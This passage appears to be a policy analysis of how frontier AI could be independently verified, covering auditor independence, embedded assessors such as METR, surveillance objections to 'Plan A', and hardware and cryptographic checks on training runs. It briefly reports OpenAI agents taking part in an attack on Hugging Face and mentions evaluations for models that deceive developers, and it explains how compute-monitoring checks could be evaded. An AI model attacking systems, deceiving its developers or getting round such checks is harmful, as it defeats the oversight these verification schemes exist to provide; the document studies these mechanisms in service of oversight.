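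California has repeatedly considered compulsory audits and dropped them. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several bills that lost an audit requirement before passing, including the state's main law on frontier AI, and found that none had yet become law with one. That same month, however, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

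The Illinois bill, as the legislature passed it, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the expense. Auditors are allowed to see everything they reasonably need. State officials can read the full reports, and developers must publish summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. In Congress, a discussion draft from June 2026 would have a federal centre license verifiers and require large developers to hire one twice a year. Under both texts, however, the developer chooses its auditor.

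*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, concludes that California will need more capacity to evaluate AI. Its list of contributors illustrates how small this field is. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Another co-author works at Transluce, one of the organisations that now assess OpenAI. Developers want to hire the people who know enough to check them, so a ban on moving between auditors and developers would protect independence but might leave few willing auditors.

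### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union has a panel of independent experts who can prompt a regulator to act. Under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission chooses the members for their scientific or technical expertise, and they must be independent of every AI provider. The Commission must also aim for a fair balance of gender and geography. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They publish a declaration of their interests and may not take instructions from anyone. The EU appointed 60 members in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

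Article 90 lets the panel send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's most closely regulated class, models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

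After an alert, the Commission may demand documents and evaluate the model itself. Article 92 allows it to require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and to appoint members of the panel to do the testing. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

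This solves a problem that California left unsolved, since a developer can't keep the experts out by declining to hire them. But the experts can't open an investigation on their own. The Commission decides whether to act on their alerts, and it might hesitate if the model came from a country with which the EU was negotiating over trade. The Act's powers over general-purpose models don't include visits to data centres and mainly cover models offered in Europe. The panel would find it harder than METR would to examine a model that an American company used only in its own research.

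### How Anthropic and OpenAI admit assessors

Until late 2026, outside testing usually happened around a model's release. OpenAI has let independent organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of risks including hacking, deception and long autonomous tasks. These tests are useful, but a tester who receives a nearly finished model learns little about how the company trained it or what else is running on its chips.

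Anthropic and OpenAI have both now given assessors ongoing access. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Access similar to an employee's | A scope agreed with each organisation |
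| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | Each organisation publishes independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic's terms give one organisation broad access. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI admits more organisations but agrees in advance what each will examine, which can leave out what most needs attention. With four organisations, however, OpenAI would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome finding as one group's opinion. But these assessors have different specialities. Apollo Research, for example, looks for models that deceive their developers, while Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it computes. Their work is more complementary than overlapping, so on some questions there may still be only one qualified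 opinion.

No statute requires either company to continue these arrangements, so each could presumably decline to renew its agreements, or end them early if the contract allowed. Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work full-time inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but American bank examiners represent a government agency, and a bank can't remove them. Examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, whereas METR publishes.

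METR's record illustrates how far access depends on consent, since METR needed permission to study closed models in depth. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations from March 2023 to 22 September 2026, twelve of which METR did in partnership with the developer. It did the other three without any company's involvement, all on models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Qwen in China.

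Even with permission, readers have to trust the assessor about some of the evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It published two versions of its review and expected Anthropic to revise the risk report in line with the second. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, for which it had seen five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR says it tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. For its assessment of the four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This practice helps readers because it tells them whether the redactions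 matter without revealing the redacted information.

### Two tests of independence

METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The inquiry used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which Stan says OpenAI supplied free. METR ran the inquiry with a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

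Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and credits, but METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. The $400,000 in credits was a tiny sum for OpenAI. Assuming an hour on an H100 costs $2, it buys 200,000 hours, which is about seven minutes of the compute that OpenAI was using in December 2025.

It is a large sum for a verifier, though. Australia's AI Safety Institute would have spent roughly 8% of its annual budget of about A$7.5 million on this one inquiry. An organisation that can't afford its own credits may have to ask the company under investigation for more just as the findings become embarrassing. The company could then weaken the inquiry simply by replying slowly.

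If models in the same family share a blind spot, an investigator who relies on one of them could miss the behaviour she is looking for. She could guard against this by repeating a sample of the analysis with another company's model, or by having people read that sample.

The other test concerns the employees who talk to verifiers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

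The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. A researcher might break a confidentiality rule while telling an assessor something it ought to know. OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect. It had evidently not ended its relationship with METR, since it named METR as one of its embedded assessors about five weeks later. But assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute like this may answer only the questions she is asked,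 whatever OpenAI intended. Clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, and legal protection for those who follow them, would reduce employees' fear of speaking openly.

### Evidence on who pays the auditor

The best experiment on auditors' pay comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues studied 473 of these factories for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For 233 factories chosen at random, they assigned auditors randomly and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

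Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it shows that the changes worked together, but not how much of the improvement came from the source of the auditors' pay and how much from the rechecks.

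Studies of finance are more mixed. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment with 139 professional auditors from one of the largest accounting firms. The auditors judged five sets of accounts. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside party had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. Neither side paid the auditors, so the bias came only from imagining whose side they were on.

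In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied audits of 1,158 American companies in financial distress to see whether auditors who earned more from a client were less likely to warn that it might fail. They found no significant link, and thought the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. But because every company in the sample paid its own auditor, the study only compares larger fees with smaller ones. It can't show how auditors would have behaved if somebody else had paid them.

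Credit ratings offer a cleaner comparison because one agency changed who paid it. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of company bonds until 1974, when it began charging the companies, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, and the difference disappeared after the switch.

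AI verifiers seem more exposed to this pressure than accountants. A big accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, whereas a verifier of frontier models has perhaps five possible clients. Verifiers also have less to fear from lawsuits, since courts have hardly begun to consider who is liable for a careless AI audit. METR avoids the direct conflict by refusing payment, but an industry of auditors couldn't do the same without another source of money.

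### Making verifiers less dependent

With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay the verifiers, so no company could punish a bad report by withholding a fee. Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding in a June 2026 policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. American law already uses a similar arrangement for the board that inspects accounting firms, which gets most of its funding from a compulsory fee that public companies pay in proportion to their market value.

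An AI fund could charge by compute instead. If the five leading developers had paid for a $100 million fund in proportion to the compute each was using in December 2025, OpenAI would have paid about $28 million and SpaceXAI about $10 million. The payments would have to be compulsory, because the largest contributor to a voluntary fund could threaten to leave, which would bring back the old problem on a larger scale.

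Pooling the money isn't enough if developers still choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor would get more work. In Gujarat the researchers assigned auditors at random. An agency such as California's could do the same with the verifiers it designates, although SB 813 doesn't require it to. The US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a public board that would assign rating agencies to complex financial products. Congress replaced the board with a study in the final 2010 law, and the regulator never adopted the plan. Random assignment also needs several organisations that can do the same job. If there were only a handful of specialists, an agency could at best rotate them and have a second organisation recheck a sample of the work.

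Providing compute for verifiers is difficult because hardware alone doesn't give them access to closed models. Governments have started to build public supercomputers for research, including Britain's Isambard-AI, which has about 5,400 advanced chips. A verifier could use such a machine to test any model whose weights are public, or to run an open model as an investigative tool. It couldn't run GPT-6 or Claude there unless the developer handed over the weights, which developers guard closely. For closed models, it would be more practical to legally require developers to supply a fixed amount of use. The verifier could then use the model without asking the developer, and the developer couldn't reduce that amount during an inquiry.

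Researchers who are not official verifiers also need access, since they may investigate questions that nobody has commissioned a study of. Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies to promise not to sue researchers, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith. This promise would protect researchers who already have ordinary access, but it wouldn't give them deeper access.

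The EU has gone further with social media and other large online platforms. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a national regulator can approve researchers who are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep data secure. The platform must then give them the data they need to study risks to the public. It can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose another way to meet the researchers' needs, and the regulator decides. A similar rule for frontier AI could give approved researchers access to internal models, safety tests or totals of compute use. It would also give the regulator much influence over who studies AI companies, so having more than one body approve researchers would be safer.

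## The case against building the system

Some people object to all of these arrangements, no matter who runs them, because the people in charge change. Presidents lose elections and agencies get new directors, but chip registers, monitoring devices and halt switches stay in place for their successors. These critics expect that a system that can see and stop all large-scale computing will eventually be used by someone its designers wanted to keep out. They think it would be safer not to build it, and to spread AI capability so widely that nobody can control everyone else's.

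Ramez Naam, a technologist and author, calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" in a comment that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Naam accepts that the plan's authors want to prevent authoritarianism, but thinks their proposals would produce it. He says the proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He does favour some oversight, including third-party audits of AI companies.

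The damage a captured system could do depends partly on how its off switch works. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguishes a button that stops everyone's compute from one that lets its holders cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. He considers Plan A's mutual destruction to be the first kind, and a big improvement. The chip licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose look more like the second, since an authority that renews each chip's licence separately can refuse renewal for particular chips.

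### Surveillance through AI use

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* sets out the surveillance objection at length. Under Plan A, nearly all AI use would take place in data centres where governments could read it through optical taps. The plan also predicts that the whole economy will run on AI. People would use it to manage a business, design a product or plan an election campaign, so a government with the taps could read an opposition party's strategy while the party was still writing it. The critique compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on your computer.

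Plan A does include a privacy measure called zero data retention, which means that an AI company doesn't store what users ask or what the model replies. But the critic reports that the plan would cap how much of the world's compute could work this way:

| What happens to conversations | Worldwide cap (H100-equivalents) | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stores them | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
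| "Probabilistic" zero retention, presumably storage of a random sample | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No promise against storage | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The Plan A author who replied to the essay didn't dispute these figures. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users, so the fully private allowance for the whole world would be about a ninth of that. The same chips can process more queries as models become more efficient, but the critic says only comparatively weak models would qualify.

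The middle tier allows more, about one H100-equivalent for every 80 people on Earth. Its value depends on how likely the system is to store a conversation. If the system kept 1% of conversations, someone who had three a day would more likely than not have at least one stored within a month.

A promise not to store conversations also doesn't stop anyone from reading them as they happen. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but a prompt normally sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). The critic also complains that Plan A includes elaborate threats against a country that leaves the deal but none against a government that quietly starts keeping records. Washington has strong reasons to care about China's training runs but much weaker ones to care about Chinese users' privacy, and the same is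 true in reverse.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and worked on Plan A, replies that companies already monitor people's chats. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, he cites a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over violent posts, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided not to.

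The example shows that privacy is already limited, but also that a company stood between the user and the police. A commenter on the critical essay similarly argues that under American law, the government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations if it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, and would have to lie to the company about its reasons to get round that limit. With direct access to the hardware, the government could get the conversations without asking the company.

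Pressure to keep records can also come from people with good motives. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised eligible business customers that the company would not keep their prompts or the model's replies. Even this promise has an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic had announced that it would store data from its most capable models for 30 days, although it expected the plan to be unpopular and risky for its business. Anthropic later changed the plan to let business customers keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

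Both companies faced the problem that some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software one day and about avoiding its security tools the next. A government responsible for preventing AI disasters would have the same reason to keep records, and could require every company to do so.

The Plan A author mainly replies that every alternative except a complete halt would be worse for privacy, because it would leave frontier AI in the hands of fewer companies and countries. One commenter adds that European governments would want AI they could trust with state secrets, so they might audit one another's providers, and ordinary people could use the same services. The critic doubts that governments would offer such protection to foreigners. His doubt is reasonable, but companies with equally good models would still have a commercial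 reason to compete on privacy if customers could switch.

Governments might also be able to check on AI companies without reading users' conversations. In November, Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, published a narrower scheme for checking how AI companies divide their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) would have each company log every job its chips do. For example, the entry for a customer's request would list an account identifier, the model, the chip time and the amount of text, but not the text itself. This would be far less intrusive, though it would still record who used AI and how much. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, and that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Opponents can reasonably expect gaps in the evidence to be used to justify closer inspection.

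### The comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander thinks people who call chip regulation a surveillance state have forgotten how governments regulate other products. He gives the example of Xanax, an addictive anxiety drug whose factories and pharmacies already follow rules like those proposed for chips. Pharmacists enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply still costs only $14. Doctors and patients put up with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages, but most other people barely notice the rules.

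He expects similar rules to move AI chips from about the median level of regulation among American industries to the top 5%. The rules should be easier to enforce than those for medicines because there are fewer factories and larger companies own them. They would also build on existing practice, since the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China already requires exporters to investigate their customers.

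Plan A's controls would start with a few large companies but might later extend to consumer devices. The plan wouldn't require a licence for a phone or laptop. Alexander cites its estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. But if production of consumer devices were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. At current growth rates that point would come in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI caused an economic boom.

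The comparison is a good answer to the claim that governments can't track chips without tyranny, but not to the surveillance objection. A prescription database covers one narrow part of a patient's life, whereas the taps could expose almost anything a person asks an AI system to do. Alexander's summary of the chip rules doesn't mention the taps. He also presents zero retention as a way to end the monitoring of chats, which is hard to reconcile with a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The holder of a halt switch could also disable a hospital's AI, but a drug inspector can't remotely disable the medicine already on its shelves.

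### Open-weight models as a counterweight

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company can run a copy on its own servers and keep its conversations in-house. People without servers can choose among competing hosts, including some that specialise in privacy. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had no copy to fall back on, but users of an open-weight model would have had one.

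Open-weight models may also protect people who never run one. The critic compares them to strong encryption. If many ordinary people use encryption, using it doesn't make anyone look suspicious, and people who come to fear their government can switch to it. Open weights also help independent verifiers, because organisations such as METR can study the models without a company's consent.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander says nobody would search people's computers for existing models, which would gradually fall behind. He accepts that the ban is a real loss of freedom. He also suspects there may be little left to ban by then, because training a leading open-weight model now costs more than $100 million and a company that had spent $10 billion on one would be reluctant to give it away.

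The ban exists because a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can copy and alter. In July 2026 Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which would give anyone the hacking ability that worried the White House in June. When a commenter predicted that terrorists would engineer pandemics without a ban, a Plan A author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that it might be tolerable if the world had strengthened its defences enough by then. His offer to drop the ban is less reassuring than it first appears, because it relies heavily on defences that don't exist yet.

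Plan A would substitute published research for open weights, which would help a country or a large company much more than a small firm, because training a model takes far more compute than running a finished one. Users whose government censored its models could turn to a foreign provider, but Alexander notes that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block Americans. Some people would evade the block, though he guesses they would be the same technically skilled people who could have run an open-weight model.

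Even a model with open weights takes a lot of hardware to run. *Turning industrial safety buffers into AI inference sites*, an engineering proposal, estimates that one or two racks of new Nvidia chips could serve between 10,000 and 100,000 users with a model of one to two trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the larger model would take up two terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 25 of them. They would cost about $1 million if each sells for the $40,000 that Alexander quotes. A university or medium-sized company could afford this, but very few individuals could. A cluster of 25 would also exceed the 16 H100-equivalents above which MIRI's proposed treaty would require monitoring.

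Most users would therefore depend on someone else's machines, and small hosts aren't always trustworthy. In a recent test, a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, then disconnected three providers. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that one was apparently Phala, which sells only private AI services. Open weights also don't equalise how many chips each company has. If a small company and Google ran the same model, Google could still run vastly more copies.

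Open weights work better as a check on whoever controls the models than on whoever controls the chips, but they still have powerful supporters. ComplexDiscovery reports that 77 companies and organisations signed a letter in summer 2026 asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open weights. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* apparently refers to the same letter and describes it as led by Nvidia, which sells chips to the people who run open-weight models.

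### Who defines the problem

Critics of the technology industry's power, including researchers at the AI Now Institute, mostly want more oversight of AI companies. They object that compute governance lets the leading companies define what the oversight is for. If the danger is what the largest models may do in future, the companies that build those models are the leading experts on it, and governments need their help to write the rules. OpenAI staff co-wrote the standard paper on governing AI through compute, and California must consult engineers from competing AI companies on what qualifies someone to verify AI.

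Measuring AI by its compute can also miss harm from systems that use little of it. A program that screens job applicants or flags benefit claims for fraud may need very few chips, so it could treat thousands of people unfairly without an inspector noticing. Sastry and colleagues advise regulators to exempt small-scale compute, which is sensible for privacy but leaves these systems to other laws.

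Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, set out different priorities at a September panel that Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. She wanted Americans to know more about how companies develop AI and who pays for it. She also described a data centre in Memphis that she said had terrible effects on people living nearby. Rules that should have protected them already existed, she said, but officials had cut short the permit process in the rush to build. Accounting for the chips in a data centre would not reveal this kind of harm.

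The leading companies would not have chosen Plan A themselves. It would make them publish their methods, and *AI 2040: Plan A* accuses the heads of four of them of knowingly running a race that could kill everyone or give a tiny group control of the world. A government could also inspect frontier data centres and still enforce its permit rules. But legislators have limited time, and a large new inspection system would take some of it away from the problems Duffy describes. These points also leave open who would set the compute thresholds, which determine whose AI counts as dangerous.

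### Whether doing nothing spreads power

Opponents of the system usually compare it with a world in which many people and companies have AI. Plan A's supporters doubt that a race would produce that world. They expect one company to get ahead and have the only superintelligence for several months. Alexander adds that even without a dramatic takeover, a company could dominate AI as Google came to dominate search, but it would collect most of what the world now pays for human labour. Its government would then want a share of the power.

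This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that leaving AI alone will keep power dispersed, but a much weaker one to someone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Naam says he would need evidence of a fast takeoff and a risk of losing control before he changed his mind. Mowshowitz, who does expect superintelligence soon, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if it wasn't coming before 2050. Even if it is coming, the reply doesn't establish that governments need to tap ordinary conversations, since Plan A says the system could work with much more privacy.

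Buterin doesn't know which of these worlds he is in, so he favours measures that would help in both. His examples include cryptography, secure hardware that anyone can examine, and better protection against pandemics. Mowshowitz thinks these measures are worth taking but wouldn't be nearly enough against superintelligence.

Buterin also suggests that the two sides agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could accept the deal because they don't expect these events, and people worried about AI could accept it because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how often people have ignored earlier warning signs. It would also take years to track chips and fit them with halt switches, so governments would have to start before any of the agreed events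 happened, but opponents mainly object to building those controls at all.

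## Whether checks can be made without giving the checker secrets or control

Much of the argument over who should inspect data centres is about what the inspectors would learn. American companies don't want Chinese officials to see their training methods, and Plan A's critics don't want any official to see what people ask an AI system. If a check could return only "within the rules" or "not", both objections would be much weaker, and it would matter less whose officials ran it. Someone could still misuse a halt switch, but a check doesn't have to include one.

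Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually build confidential checks on any work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. Three use hardware and three rely on people.

| Layer | What it measures | What the checker learns | Whose hardware the checker must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The models, data and code each chip runs | As little as a pass or fail | The developer's own chips, and the firms that made them | Versions exist, but skilled attackers could probably defeat them |
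| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Taps that both sides have examined | Pilots |
| Analog sensors | Power draw, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Roughly how much work the chips did, and of what kind | Sensors that both sides have examined | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | What an employee reports, within an agreed scope | None | Could start soon |
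| Interviews | Employees' answers, and whether they agree | Answers to agreed questions | None | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacked systems | Possibly far more than the rule requires | Only its own | In use |

### Hardware and people

In the first layer, AI chips record their own work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then log every job and sign the log with a key stored in the chip. Confidential Computing lets an agreed program test encrypted data without showing the data to anyone. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used some for confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

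However, a foreign checker would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and these features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this because they are separate devices that technicians can add to existing chips. Both governments could agree on one simple, public design, watch the devices being made, and take a random sample apart to look for hidden functions. Taps that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary networking equipment, and the owner would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Sensors can be simpler, but they measure the work only from outside, so a small project could go undetected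 within their margin of error. Keeping that margin small might take one sensor per chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

The human layers depend on how many people work on a big project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that the number could fall as AI systems take over engineering work, leaving fewer people to report a violation. Intelligence agencies don't need the other country's cooperation, and IFP wants American agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign compute. But an agency that breaks into a developer's network can read whatever it finds there, so this layer is the least like a check that returns only a pass or fail.

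### Re-running a declared training run

Sensors can show that chips were in use, but not that a developer did the work it declared. The leading way to test a declaration is to repeat part of the work. Yonadav Shavit set out this idea in 2023, and Baker and colleagues develop it further.

Suppose the developer at the imaginary site with 100,000 chips declares its training run of 6 million chip-days. It divides the run into 10,000 segments of 600 chip-days, each lasting about 13 minutes. At the end of every segment, it saves a copy of the model, together with the code and data used.

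The developer then commits to this record. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file or find another file that gives the same string. The developer adds random characters to each segment's file so that nobody can test guesses about its contents, then hashes each file. It hashes the 10,000 results together and gives the checker the final 64 characters. The checker learns nothing about the model, but the developer can no longer change the record unnoticed.

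The two sides choose which segments to test only after this. Each supplies a random number, and the sum determines the choice. Both sides hand over a hash of their number before revealing it, so neither can pick its number after seeing the other's.

The test takes place in a jointly secured cluster, a small group of computers that both sides protect. The checker supplies and operates the machines, so it knows that nobody has rigged them. The developer controls the room around them, where it blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets only an agreed message out.

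The cluster receives the records of 100 training segments. For each segment, it checks that the record matches its hash, repeats the training from the saved starting point, and compares the result with the saved end point. The two will match only approximately, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. The cluster can also test whether the model, data and code follow the rules. The only output that leaves the building is "pass" or "fail".

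Re-running 100 segments takes 60,000 chip-days, which is 1% of the original effort and would keep about 667 chips busy for 90 days. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, the chance of picking at least one false segment would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 63%, and the checker would need about 300 segments to reach 95%. These figures assume that the cluster detects every false segment it re-runs. Baker and colleagues say a developer might be able to fake some results, and they list better tests for this among the unsolved problems.

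A pass-or-fail verdict reveals only one bit of information, while a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Even a dishonest checker could not steal the model through the verdict alone.

But a pass covers only the declared run. To find out what happened during the million undeclared chip-days, the checker would have to compare the declared work with the sensor readings. Signs of hidden work could include declared jobs that ran unusually slowly, chips that drew more power than those jobs needed, or a pattern of power use that didn't match the jobs.

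### Who holds the keys

Different parties could hold the secret keys that control such a system. The developer would keep the key to its own records and use it only to open the chosen segments inside the jointly secured cluster. Both sides could sign each verdict, so neither could forge one. A key that lets chips keep running is more dangerous, because anyone who controls it alone could stop the chips by withholding it.

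Cryptographers can split a key into shares so that using it requires a set number of those shares. For example, chips could need regular licence renewals to keep working, with the United States, China and an international agency each holding one share of the renewal key.

| Shares needed to renew the licence | Who can keep the chips running | Who can stop them by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | Any one holder | Only all three together |
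| Two of three | Any two | Any two |
| All three | Only all three together | Any one holder |

Requiring more approvals therefore doesn't always restrain power. If all three holders must agree to renew the licence, any one of them can shut the chips down by refusing. Plan A's halt switch works this way on purpose, since American chips would need a regular code from China. If chips instead run until they receive a stop order signed by all three, any one holder can prevent a shutdown.

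Requiring several parties to approve enforcement, as Baker and colleagues suggest, helps only if the parties are independent. If a key is split into five shares and any three are enough to use it, three close allies with one share each can use it without the other two holders.

A foreign checker could also work without a veto. A country's own computers would issue the licences, and the checker would only monitor the messages to and from them, so it would know which licences the country had granted but couldn't withhold any.

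### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running work in a jointly secured cluster still requires both sides to trust the building and its guards. A zero-knowledge proof replaces most of that trust with mathematics by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In a well-known illustration, you hold a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. She hides them behind her back, either swaps them or leaves them as they are, and shows them to you again. You say whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and you would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers she is convinced, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

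For a training run, the developer would hash its data and its finished model, then prove that an agreed training program produces that model from that data. The checker would never handle the weights. The difficulty is that the proof takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to express every step of the arithmetic as equations and prove that all of them hold.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas, Katz and colleagues (2024) took 15 minutes to prove one training step for a model with 10 million weights, a step an ordinary computer can do in under a second. Checking the proof took 0.13 seconds. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion weights, again very roughly a thousand times as long as the pass itself.

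If a proof took a thousand times as much computation as the training itself, proving the hypothetical training run would take 6 billion chip-days. With H100 chips, that would occupy all of the world's AI compute as of the end of 2025 for about 300 days. Newer methods may be faster, but they would have to be about 100,000 times faster to use as little compute as re-running 1% of the segments.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more practical for small claims. A developer could hash its compute log and prove that the entries add up to the total it reported, or that no single job exceeded a limit, without revealing any entries. The proof wouldn't show that the log was accurate, so the checker would still need sensors or inspections.

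### Prototypes and power measurements

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Little money was available for that research. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of secure monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for similar hardware.

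On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

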